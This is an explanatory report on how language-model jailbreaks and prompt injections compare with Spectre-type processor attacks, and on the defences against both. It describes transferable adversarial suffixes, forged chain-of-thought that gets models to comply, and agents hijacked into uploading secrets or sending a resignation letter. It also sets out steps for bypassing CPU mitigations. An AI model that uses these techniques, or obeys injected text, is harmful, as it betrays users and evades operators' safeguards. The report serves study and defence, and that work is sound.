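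To make a suffix universal, the search adds up the losses for several requests and picks the replacement that most reduces the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix per model on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. Vicuna-7B's suffix worked on 98 per cent of the new requests, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's on 84 per cent. The search can also add up losses across several models, which produces a suffix that works on all of them and possibly on models the attacker can't inspect.

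### Transfer in 2023

An attack transfers when it is built on one model and works on another. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

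| Model | Request alone | One suffix (Vicuna and Guanaco) | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

Zou and colleagues generated eight answers to each request for Google's PaLM-2 and counted a success if any was harmful, which raises the attack's measured success rate. They suggested that the OpenAI models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's Claude 2 resisted nearly all the suffixes, so even in 2023 one attack did not break every model.

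These results showed that an attacker could build a jailbreak on a free model and use it on a commercial one, but the success rates are for models that are now several generations old.

### Transfer to newer models

Hofer and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on GPT-5, using prompt injections instead of jailbreaks, and found that strings optimised on small open models did not carry over. This may partly be because taking over an agent requires a correct tool command, which is harder to obtain than a compliant answer. They also cite a large competition in attacking agents, which found significant barriers to transfer between open models and the leading commercial ones. *SlotGCG* (2026), which also searches for the best positions for the added tokens, reports that universal attacks built on Vicuna-7B transfer to a range of other models about as well as the original suffixes or better.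 Transfer from small open models to the strongest commercial ones seems to have become unreliable, but this evidence doesn't show that it has ended.

Low transfer also doesn't make a model safe from attacks designed for it. Hofer and colleagues' TAP injections reached their 5 per cent on GPT-5 by querying GPT-5 itself, without access to its parameters.

Suffixes still transfer well between requests on small open models. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports on 1,200 suffixes made on Google's Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request. Most also worked on at least 2 per cent of the other requests tried. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a test of 15 suffixes from five open models. The best one worked on 93.1 per cent of other requests, although its loss indicated that the search had failed. Suffixes with a high loss worked on an average of 71.3 per cent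 of other requests, compared with 46.3 per cent for those with a low loss. Fifteen suffixes are a small sample, but Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in transfer between models, where success rose in the first half of the search and then declined as the suffix became too closely fitted to the models it was built on.

The search can also be short. *AnchorRep* reports that after ten steps on the open model Mistral-7B, suffixes worked on 30 per cent of new requests. Zou and colleagues usually ran 500 steps. If a blocklist stops one suffix, an attacker can therefore make another with little computation, at least for a model of this kind.

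In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside four small open models, making 10,000 suffixes for each. Earlier work had identified a "refusal direction", which is a model's average internal activations on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Pushing the activations along this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and pushing them the other way makes it answer harmful ones. Suffixes that moved requests further against the refusal direction transferred better, and requests that lay less far along it to begin with were easier to jailbreak. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained at most 4.8 per cent of the variation in whether a suffix worked on both.

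These findings help explain why one string can make a model comply with requests on unrelated subjects that it would otherwise refuse. Refusal in these models depends heavily on a single internal quantity, and a suffix that lowers it does so for many requests.

### How models identify who is speaking

The most direct evidence about the cause of prompt injection comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They studied how a model tells apart the operator's instructions, the user's messages, tool output, its own answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before answering. The chat template marks each of these roles in the context window, but Ye and colleagues found that the models they examined relied more on how a text was written than on its markers.

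Their first experiments used an attack called CoT Forgery. The attacker has another language model write a passage that imitates the target's chain of thought and argues that a harmful request is permissible, then adds the passage to the request. They tested this with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models: two open ones (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate exceeded 80 per cent on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and was between 17 and 52 per cent on the GPT-5 models.

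Ye and colleagues then hid the attack in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The page contained an instruction to upload a file of secrets from the user's computer. A fake user command alone worked in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 per cent. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on all the models tested. The web-page version is a prompt injection, whereas the chat version is a jailbreak because the attacker is the person typing. Ye and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both.

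Two variations suggest that the forged passages did not work by persuasion. In the first, Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as a rule allowing help with making cocaine if the user is wearing a green shirt. The attack still succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent with the plausible ones. In the second, they kept the argument but had a language model rephrase it without the typical style of the target's reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

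To see what happened inside the models, they built role probes. They took ordinary web text, placed the same passage between the markers of each role, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. Ye and colleagues then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b:

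- With the correct markers, the probe gave the chain of thought an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning, and gave the user's messages 3 per cent.
- With all markers removed, the figure for the chain of thought was still 83 per cent.
- With the whole conversation marked as the user's text, it was 85 per cent, and the probability that this passage came from the user was only 2 per cent.

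The probe had never seen reasoning-like text in training, so the writing style must have produced much the same internal activations as the markers do. The same held for the usual form of indirect injection. Ye and colleagues marked users' messages as tool output in 200 real conversations and ran the conversations through four models. The average probability that the messages came from a user stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the probability that they were tool output never exceeded 20 per cent.

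Finally, they tested whether these probabilities predict attacks. They wrapped one fixed command in 212 different framings, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a file. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts in the group where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being a user's message, and in 70 per cent in the group where it gave the highest. For forged reasoning in chats, the corresponding rates were 9 and 90 per cent.

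This is strong evidence about the models tested. The command stayed the same in the agent experiment, so its content cannot explain the difference in success. The rephrasing experiment is weaker evidence, because a rewritten passage may differ from the original in more than style. Ye and colleagues could use their probes only on models whose activations they could read, and they chose four with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For GPT-5, they showed that the attack worked, but not what happened inside the model. They also leave open whether other kinds of attack share this cause, so the findings do not yet extend to universal suffixes.

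Newer models resist CoT Forgery better. In a write-up last updated in June 2026, Ye and colleagues report that the leading commercial models can mostly defend against it, apparently by discounting reasoning that does not sound like their own. They think this is the wrong remedy because a model that discounts reasoning-like text may also stop acting on its real chain of thought, making that chain of thought a poorer guide to its behaviour. They also cite a May 2026 study in which automated injections still succeeded 11 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 per cent against GPT-5.4.

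### Is either flaw inherent?

Charles Ye told MIT Technology Review that there was "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". The magazine's article, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* (2026), goes further and presents the paper as arguing that complete security is impossible. The paper does not prove this. It measures how certain existing models identify roles, and it lists as an open question how design and training could achieve a clean separation. The claim that no amount of training will suffice is a conjecture, though a reasonable one given the record. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, wrote that "zero agentic AI systems" were secure against these attacks, but that judgement covers the systems of the time, not all possible ones.

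Sarah Ball and Frauke Kreuter, who also worked on the study of suffix transfer, proved a formal result about a narrower question in 2025 with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three others. Given standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter outside the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This is because a model with more computing power than its filter can unlock a message that the filter cannot read, much as in the Grok attack. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee based only on a filter with less computing power than the model behind it. It does not show that every commercial model is impossible to filter in this way, or rule out a model that unlocks the message and then refuses.

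The case that adversarial suffixes exploit an inherent flaw rests mainly on experience with image recognition. Zou and colleagues point out that small, deliberate changes to an image can still fool classifiers after years of research. Known defences require a lot of computation, make the classifier less accurate and usually cover only a narrow kind of attack, so companies almost never use them. Language models could prove just as hard to defend, but this is an argument from analogy. Transferred attacks failed on GPT-5, which is some evidence that developers can at least make attacks harder to reuse.

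Some results also support the view that training can separate instructions from data. McHugh and colleagues describe work by Yi and others in which additional training brought the success rate of indirect injections close to zero without making the model worse at its tasks. The usual reply is that such tests contain known attacks. A model may have learned to recognise those attacks without learning that tool output has no authority, in which case a new wording will succeed. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that models trained to separate roles often relied on shortcuts, such as how near a text was to the start of the input. They proposed changing the position numbers that accompany each token to show the model more clearly where one role ends and the next begins.

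Other researchers want to mark each token's source in its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. An attacker could not forge this mark by writing text. But companies already stop outsiders from inserting real role markers, and the attacks work anyway because the models give too much weight to style. The new mark would therefore help only if the model learned to rely on it even when the style suggests a different source. Role probes are one way to check this, since they can show whether a defence has changed how a model represents roles or has only taught it to recognise more attacks.

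Even if a model identified every source correctly, part of the problem would remain for a general-purpose agent, because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document. They may ask it to install a program according to its manual or deal with the requests in a colleague's e-mail. A rule against following any instructions in tool output would stop the attack, but it would also prevent these uses. An application that only summarises documents would lose little under such a rule, because it doesn't need to follow instructions in them. Without the rule, a general-purpose agent would have to determine which instructions the user wants it to follow, and an attacker could try to influence that decision.

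Florian Tramèr, who worked on the calendar example, told MIT Technology Review that training and monitoring together make leading models "much harder to prompt-inject now", but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses.

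## Processor mitigations since 2018 and how they were bypassed

Processors have a longer record of partial defences than language models do. The first mitigations for Spectre and Meltdown reached users in January 2018, and some were so rushed that vendors had to withdraw them. Researchers have since repeatedly found ways around the Spectre defences, and vendors have kept adding more.

### The first defences

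The main defence against Meltdown is kernel page-table isolation. A page table is the list the processor uses to find the physical location of each of a program's memory addresses. The operating system keeps two lists, one with almost no kernel memory for use while the program runs, and a full one for use while the kernel runs. It switches lists whenever a program makes a system call (a request to the kernel, for example to read a file) and again when the kernel returns control. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured about 200 clock cycles per switch on two older Intel chips, where the instructions for entering and leaving the kernel take only 40 to 50 cycles each. Kocher and colleagues pointed out that this defence does not protect against Spectre.

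Programmers can defend against Spectre variant 1 by placing a barrier, the serialisation instruction described earlier, after a bounds check, or by masking the index. Masking lets speculation continue but replaces an out-of-range index with zero, using an instruction whose result the processor computes rather than predicts. The speculative read then returns the array's first entry instead of a secret. Firefox's JavaScript engine inserts masks automatically, which slowed the Octane 2 browser benchmark by about 4 per cent in Behrens's tests. Similar checks on object types slowed it by about 6 per cent. Linux kernel developers mostly mark risky places by hand, and Behrens could not measure any slowdown from this.

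For variant 2, defenders had to control where the processor predicted indirect branches would go. Intel and AMD added controls through microcode, the chip's updatable internal software. Intel designed one of them, indirect branch restricted speculation (IBRS), to stop ordinary programs from influencing the kernel's predictions. On older chips, the operating system had to activate IBRS at every entry to the kernel, and Behrens found that it disabled indirect branch prediction altogether, even within ordinary programs. Linux developers considered it too slow and chose retpoline, a software replacement for indirect branches that added 13 to 50 cycles to each one. Newer Intel chips have an enhanced IBRS, which uses only predictions trained at the same privilege level and adds at most about one cycle per branch.

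Another control, the indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB), clears stored predictions when the processor switches from one program to another. It took 5,573 cycles on Intel's Broadwell design from 2014 and 340 on Cascade Lake from 2019.

Browser makers had a different problem, because pages from several websites could share one process. They made JavaScript's clocks less precise, but this only slows attackers, who can repeat their measurements or build their own clock, as Kocher and colleagues did. Site isolation, which gives each website its own process, is more effective. A speculative read beyond an array then reaches only that site's data, though the extra processes use more memory. Firefox had still not fully deployed site isolation in September 2026, according to *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) by VUSec, a university research group that has found many processor flaws.

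### Slowdowns by workload

On 2 January 2018, a day before the official announcement, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* roughly estimated the slowdown from page-table isolation at 5 to 30 per cent. A test with the PostgreSQL database showed a slowdown of 17 to 23 per cent. Behrens later measured the combined slowdown from all of Linux's default mitigations, and from those in Firefox, on eight Intel and AMD processors released between 2014 and 2021.

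| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| System calls (LEBench) | Over 30 per cent on older Intel chips, under 3 per cent on the newest |
| JavaScript in Firefox (Octane 2) | About 15 to 25 per cent on old and new chips |
| System calls inside a virtual machine, with the host's mitigations on or off | Within 3 per cent either way |
| Heavy computation in one program (PARSEC) | Usually within 0.5 per cent, never more than 2 |

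The early estimate was therefore reasonable for programs that constantly call the kernel on an older Intel chip, but much too high for programs that mostly calculate. Page-table isolation accounted for about 10 percentage points of the slowdown in system calls. Clearing buffers inside the chip to stop MDS, the later flaw, caused much of the rest, taking about 500 cycles each time the kernel returned control to a program.

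The slowdown in system calls largely disappeared, mainly because chip makers removed the underlying flaws from newer chips, which no longer needed these two mitigations. The slowdown in JavaScript remained because no commercial high-performance chip had a hardware remedy for variant 1.

In January 2022, Behrens was cautiously optimistic because defending against the attacks of the preceding years had caused little additional slowdown. Later that year, researchers published Retbleed, an attack on retpoline. SecurityWeek reported that the defences against Retbleed slowed processors by up to 28 per cent.

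Linux leaves some defences off by default because they slow programs too much. One blocks Speculative Store Bypass, a Spectre variant from 2018 in which the processor reads a memory location before an earlier write to it has finished. Behrens found that this defence slowed one computation benchmark by up to 34 per cent. In January 2022 Linux stopped applying it automatically to sandboxed programs such as Firefox, and now applies it only to programs that enable it. Linux also leaves hyperthreading, which lets two threads share one core, on for chips vulnerable to MDS, although complete protection requires turning it off.

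### From retpoline to Safe RET

Ten months after the first disclosure, Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, classified the known attacks and looked for gaps in it. They found six attacks that others had overlooked: two of the Meltdown type, one of which also worked on AMD chips, and four new ways to mistrain predictors for Spectre. Meanwhile, vendors were patching each variant separately.

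Retpoline relies on how processors predict returns. A call instruction starts a function, and a return instruction goes back to the point after the call. The processor keeps a short list of expected return addresses, the return stack buffer, and uses the top entry as its prediction. Retpoline replaces an indirect branch with a call followed by a return. The call puts a harmless address at the top of the buffer, so the processor speculatively runs in a closed loop until it knows the real destination. An attacker's training of the branch target buffer then has no effect. AMD at first recommended a simpler version that placed a barrier before the branch, but switched to the standard version after researchers showed that the barrier was insufficient.

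Retbleed exploited return instructions. *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan) describes how it worked on Intel chips by emptying the return stack buffer. On AMD chips, it created collisions in the branch target buffer, so that the processor took its prediction from that buffer. Intel mitigated this by using IBRS on affected systems, and Linux later gained an alternative with less overhead that refills the return stack buffer before it runs out. AMD introduced jmp2ret, which replaces every return in the kernel with a jump to one central return instruction. The kernel clears the prediction for that instruction each time a program enters the kernel.

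The next attack was Inception, in 2023. Processors look up predictions before they have decoded an instruction, so an attacker can make them predict a call where the program has none. Inception used these phantom calls to fill the return stack buffer with an address the attacker chose, after the kernel had finished its cleaning. AMD then replaced jmp2ret with Safe RET, which makes a real call immediately before the central return so that the top entry of the buffer is harmless, whatever an attacker put there earlier.

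### Interrupt injection

In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented interrupt injection, an attack on Safe RET. They had noticed that most defences in this series clean or isolate the predictor, either on entry to the kernel or just before a protected branch, and that the processor uses the predictor a little later. The designers had assumed that nothing hostile would happen in between. With Safe RET on AMD's Zen 2 chips, the gap is only two instructions (six bytes) long.

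An interrupt can still fall into it. Interrupts are signals, for example from a timer or network card, that make the processor pause its current work and run a short kernel routine called an interrupt handler. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers with nanosecond resolution. Since the handler is part of the kernel, engineers had treated interrupts as harmless noise. On Zen 2, the attack works as follows:

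1. The attacker's program plants predictions that will produce phantom calls, as in Inception, when the interrupt handler runs.
2. The program sets a timer and makes a system call to write data. Trujillo and Yan chose this call because it often left two registers with values they had supplied.
3. The kernel reaches Safe RET and puts the harmless address at the top of the return stack buffer. A second thread on the same core keeps displacing Safe RET's instructions from the nearest caches, so the processor has to wait for them and the gap lasts longer.
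4. The timer's interrupt arrives in the gap. While the handler runs, the phantom calls put the attacker's address into the buffer.
5. The kernel resumes at the return instruction. The processor speculatively jumps to a gadget at the attacker's address, which reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache.

With the write call, interrupts hit the gap 5 to 12 per cent of the time, and about 2 per cent of the time with both registers under the attacker's control. Trujillo and Yan therefore ran the attack on all eight cores of their machine, which ran Linux 6.14 with every default mitigation enabled. They first had to locate the kernel in memory, which they did in all ten attempts, in a median time of about nine minutes. They then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at 5.47 bytes per second, with 91.97 per cent accuracy. At that rate, a megabyte would take about two days.

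An attacker can do damage with much less than a megabyte of stolen data. Trujillo and Yan searched the machine's 16 gigabytes of memory for the file where Linux stores password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack. They ran the attack ten times, for an average of 18 minutes, and found the file five times.

Trujillo and Yan also tested whether interrupts could cause mispredictions on other chips, using code they had added to the kernel. This worked in 0.037 per cent of attempts on Intel's Cascade Lake and 0.22 per cent on Arrow Lake, compared with 0.75 per cent on Zen 2. Intel chips base some predictions on a record of recent branches, and the interrupt handler's own branches changed that record after the kernel had cleaned it. AMD's Zen 4 showed no mispredictions, although Trujillo and Yan think a modified attack might work there. Intel's older Raptor Lake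 also showed none. Its protection has the same name as Arrow Lake's, but the two generations apparently implement it differently, so an administrator can't infer from the name alone that a chip is protected.

Trujillo and Yan did not build a complete attack on Intel chips. Such an attack would need a suitable gadget at an address to which the kernel itself sometimes jumps. They consider one possible because earlier research has found such gadgets.

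### How AMD, Intel and Arm responded

Trujillo and Yan reported the attack to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026. In March they contacted the Linux kernel maintainers and worked with AMD to warn cloud providers, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. AMD engineers wrote a kernel patch dated 2 June. If an interrupt occurs during Safe RET, the patched kernel adjusts the registers as though the sequence had finished and avoids the exposed return instruction, according to The Hacker News. AMD's bulletin of 6 August lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and associates the problem with Linux's implementation of Safe RET.

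Intel confirmed the behaviour and paid the researchers a bounty, but decided no further mitigation was necessary. In its statement *TONTOU* (2026), Intel related the attack to earlier ones covered by its guidance and said it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. The Hacker News checked the guidance and found no mention of interrupts. Trujillo and Yan say that Linux's default mitigations do not prevent the attack on Intel chips.

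Arm told the researchers that the attack was "passive leakage", which it does not "actively protect" against. Arm later acknowledged to The Hacker News that some of its processors might show aspects of the behaviour, but argued that an attacker would not gain direct control of the predicted destination and that its existing guidance already addressed the risks.

AMD faced a working attack on its processors, while Intel and Arm did not, which explains much of the difference. Repairs are also harder on Intel chips. Clearing the branch record again after each interrupt would leave it in the same state every time, which could make the attack more reliable. Newer Intel chips have an instruction that should avoid this problem. Blocking interrupts whenever the kernel runs would make the system too slow to respond.

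Intel's decision is still risky because someone may later demonstrate an attack. Trujillo and Yan describe an earlier case, Branch History Injection, in which a program manipulates the record of recent branches to get around enhanced IBRS. Experts at first thought this was feasible only if ordinary users could run eBPF programs in the kernel. Researchers later did it without eBPF, and Intel had to recommend further mitigations.

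### Other attacks from 2024 to 2026

Hardware controls have failed too. In *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, Wikner (2024) found that IBPB left some return predictions in place on two Intel core designs because of faulty microcode. Branch Privilege Injection (2025) exploits a delay in how Intel chips update their predictors. It lets an attacker train predictions for the kernel despite enhanced IBRS.

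VMScape attacks the boundary between a virtual machine and its host. Semiconductor Engineering (2025) reports that a malicious virtual machine on an AMD Zen 4 host could read the memory of QEMU, the host program that runs it, at 32 bytes per second. The leaked data included disk encryption keys. The discoverers found that selectively clearing the branch predictor would stop the attack with little slowdown in common situations.

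Branch Target Reuse, which VUSec disclosed in September 2026, attacks just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs and later delete it and reuse its memory. The processor may keep predictions for the deleted code and speculatively jump to where that code used to start, which can now be in the middle of new code. On recent Intel chips, VUSec used this to read the administrator's password hash from the Linux kernel at 8 bytes per second. In GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, the speculative jump could skip the mask that keeps untrusted code within its own memory. VUSec could not complete that attack because GraalVM's other activity erased the predictions too early.

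Chip makers told VUSec that they already offered controls such as IBPB and that software developers should apply them. Linux now uses IBPB on every core when a new filter program takes over memory from an old one, and Oracle has also deployed mitigations. VUSec estimated a leak of tens of bytes per second for Firefox but had not built a full attack.

In August 2026, researchers extended Spectre to commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open processor architecture. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that all the major variants worked on chips from SiFive and T-Head. Engineers can't simply copy the defences for Intel, AMD and Arm chips, because RISC-V designs vary widely and lack interfaces that let software detect how they behave.

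### The cost of a full fix

Programs run much more slowly without speculation. Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *dfence*, cite an average overhead of 300 per cent for inserting barriers throughout the programs of a standard benchmark suite, which means that the programs take four times as long. Speculative load hardening, which masks values after a misprediction, adds about 150 per cent to running time when it protects every branch, and it covers only variant 1.

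The 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference talk *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI* similarly concluded that complete protection for virtual machines would require the host to flush several buffers very often and halt neighbouring cores, an overhead the speakers considered unacceptable in realistic scenarios. They wanted Linux to adopt address space isolation (ASI), which keeps sensitive data out of the kernel's current address space. Behrens used a related idea in an experimental kernel called Ward. Standard mitigations slowed a common command of the version-control program Git by 24.6 per cent, and Ward reduced the slowdown to 11.2 per cent. However, Ward required changes throughout the kernel, which would be far harder to make in Linux.

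Researchers have also proposed new hardware, including processors that use taint tracking. These track data they have read speculatively and delay instructions that could reveal it. Davoli and colleagues write that the extensive changes to chips, and the resulting complexity and cost, have hindered adoption. They propose instead a new instruction, dfence, that holds back one chosen value until the processor has confirmed that its speculation was correct, while other instructions continue. On an experimental RISC-V processor, dfence slowed cryptographic programs by less than 1 per cent on average.

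That figure is not directly comparable with the 150 per cent for speculative load hardening, because the tests covered only cryptographic code, whose programmers usually know which values are secret. Dfence also relies on other defences against variant 2. A chip maker that adopted Dfence would still depend on software developers to use it in the right places.

Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, argues that the industry has chosen badly because older mitigations remain the most popular, even though newer proposals are more comprehensive and perform better. If this continues, she expects generations of processors that are slowed by layers of mitigations and still vulnerable. The history of retpoline and its successors fits that description, although Behrens's measurements show that a slowdown can shrink when a new chip makes a mitigation unnecessary.

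### How Linux reports mitigations

Linux reports each machine's status in the directory `/sys/devices/system/cpu/vulnerabilities`. Each known flaw has a short text file that typically reads "Not affected", "Vulnerable", or "Mitigation" followed by the name of the active defence. Monitoring software can read these files on thousands of machines, so a company doesn't have to work out each computer's protection from its chip model and software version.

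A system can be "Vulnerable" by choice. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* encourages administrators to consider which kinds of attack matter for how they use a system, and to turn off mitigations for the rest to regain speed. For example, a machine that runs only its owner's programs may not need protection between users.

"Mitigation" can also be misleading, because the status file records whether a defence is active, not whether anyone has found a way around it. When The Hacker News checked the documentation for Inception's file, `spec_rstack_overflow`, on 6 August 2026, the description of the possible values did not mention interrupts. AMD's bulletin gave no CVE number or kernel version, so to find out whether a machine was protected against interrupt injection, an administrator had to know the title of the patch and search for it.

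### Whether attacks have become harder

Most of the recent attacks on well-defended systems leak data far more slowly than Horn's did in 2018, though leak rates allow only a rough comparison. One exception is Chimera, a demonstration in *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025). It read kernel memory at 24,628 bits (about 3,080 bytes) per second.

| Attack | Target | Bytes per second |
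|---|---|---|
| Horn, variant 1 (2018) | Linux kernel on Intel, using eBPF | About 2,000 |
| Horn, variant 2 (2018) | Host memory, from a virtual machine on Intel | About 1,500 |
| Chimera (2025) | Kernel memory, using eBPF | About 3,080 |
| VMScape (2025) | QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 host | 32 |
| Interrupt injection (2026) | Linux kernel on AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 |
| Branch Target Reuse (2026) | Linux kernel on Intel | 8 |
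| RISC-V attack (2026) | Linux kernel on T-Head C910 | 338 |

Chimera relies on eBPF, as did Horn's attack on variant 1. Linux systems now commonly deny eBPF to ordinary users, and Trujillo and Yan count this among the deployed defences. An attacker who can't use eBPF has to find vulnerable code already in the kernel.

The recent attacks also need more steps than Horn's attack through eBPF. Trujillo and Yan had to combine phantom calls from Inception with precise timers, cache displacement and gadgets that matched the two registers they controlled. This takes expertise and much work for each type of chip, which may be one reason researchers know of so little real-world exploitation. The comparison is imperfect, because the attacks target different chips and boundaries, and researchers often stop improving an attack once it works.

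A slower leak can do as much harm as a faster one. VMScape leaks data fast enough to read a 256-bit encryption key in one second, once the attacker has found the key in memory. VUSec reached the password hash by following the kernel's pointers from one data structure to the next, so it had to read very little memory.

*SpecIBT* (2026) reports that new attacks still sometimes succeed even against Linux, whose developers have worked on Spectre for years. It attributes many bypasses to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and overly optimistic assumptions. The faulty IBPB microcode was an implementation mistake, and Safe RET depended on an assumption about interrupts. Engineers could correct both without changing how processors speculate, but neither correction protects against future errors of the same kind.

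The researchers who attacked RISC-V chips found that these chips face the same well-developed attacks as older architectures but lack their years of hardening. They read kernel memory about 40 to 60 times faster than interrupt injection and Branch Target Reuse did on AMD and Intel chips. The gap gives some idea of how much the accumulated defences help, although differences between the processors may account for part of it.

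## Language-model mitigations and how far they reduce the risk

Language models still lack a firm boundary between instructions and data, so their developers rely on partial defences, as chip makers do with Spectre. They train models to resist hostile text, use classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, and design the surrounding software to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Training and classifiers make attacks less likely to succeed. Some system designs can rule out particular attacks, but they also restrict what the model can do for its user.

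### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI built an attacker, a language model that writes prompt injections, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a reward. The process is a loop:

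1. The attacker model drafts an injection, for example hostile text for an e-mail.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises the draft using that record, often several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, so that it learns to ignore them and keep to the user's request.
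5. The attacker model looks for weaknesses in the updated agent.

In one attack that OpenAI found this way, an e-mail in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead. The attacker model also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. It has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose.

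Training a model on practice attacks helps only as far as those attacks resemble future ones. Adding more of them can make a model easier to hijack, as happened to agents in research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may contain mostly repetitions of one.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Many classifiers for prompt injection are versions of BERT, an older language model, trained further on harmless prompts and known attacks. An application runs the classifier on text before the main model reads it, or on the model's answer before the user sees it. If the classifier flags the text, the application returns a standard refusal. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without retraining the main model.

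The classifier gives each text a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which the software blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Since attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose 100 of a million documents contain an injection, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It stops 90 attacks and blocks about 10,000 harmless documents.

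Some prompt injections contain nothing that looks like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. In 2025, outside researchers reported an e-mail that read like a colleague's follow-up on a restructuring and asked for an employee's name and address to be submitted to a compliance system. It worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests that used one particular user request. To catch such e-mails, a classifier would have to judge whether they were honest, often without knowing anything about the company or the sender.

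A classifier against jailbreaks has a somewhat easier task, because it can look for a dangerous subject in the answer, however the user worded the request. Anthropic uses such classifiers in Claude Fable, its most capable model for general use. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had led the US government to impose export controls in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies to a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

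### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and others proposed in 2025, assumes that hostile text will deceive a model and limits the consequences. It leaves the language model unchanged and places a custom interpreter for the programming language Python between the model and its tools. The calendar attack described earlier, in which an entry told the agent to send an e-mail, shows how the design works:

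1. A planning model receives only the user's question, which is who else is invited to an event on 26 May. It writes a short program that finds the event, extracts the guests and displays them.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the calendar entry and attaches a label recording where the data came from and who may see it.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the entry and extracts the names.
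4. Before any tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels of the data involved against a security policy. For example, a policy might allow a private document to go only to people who already have access to it.

The attacker's request never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step that sends e-mail, so the attack fails however it is worded. McHugh and colleagues describe CaMeL as the first architectural defence with formal security guarantees. The central guarantee is that untrusted data cannot directly influence the program's control flow, meaning which steps it runs and in what order. The labels and policies also limit where data may go.

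Neither protection ensures that the data is true. An attacker who can edit the calendar entry can still add a false guest, and the user will get a wrong answer. If the program does send an e-mail, the attacker may try to change the recipient, and the outcome then depends on whether someone has written a suitable policy. Side channels also remain, as CaMeL's designers acknowledge. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for every unread message, the owner of that page can count the messages.

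CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent. Some loss is hard to avoid with this design, because the planning model can't read documents and so can't take their contents into account. For example, it can't plan how to "do what the e-mail from my accountant asks" without knowing what the e-mail says.

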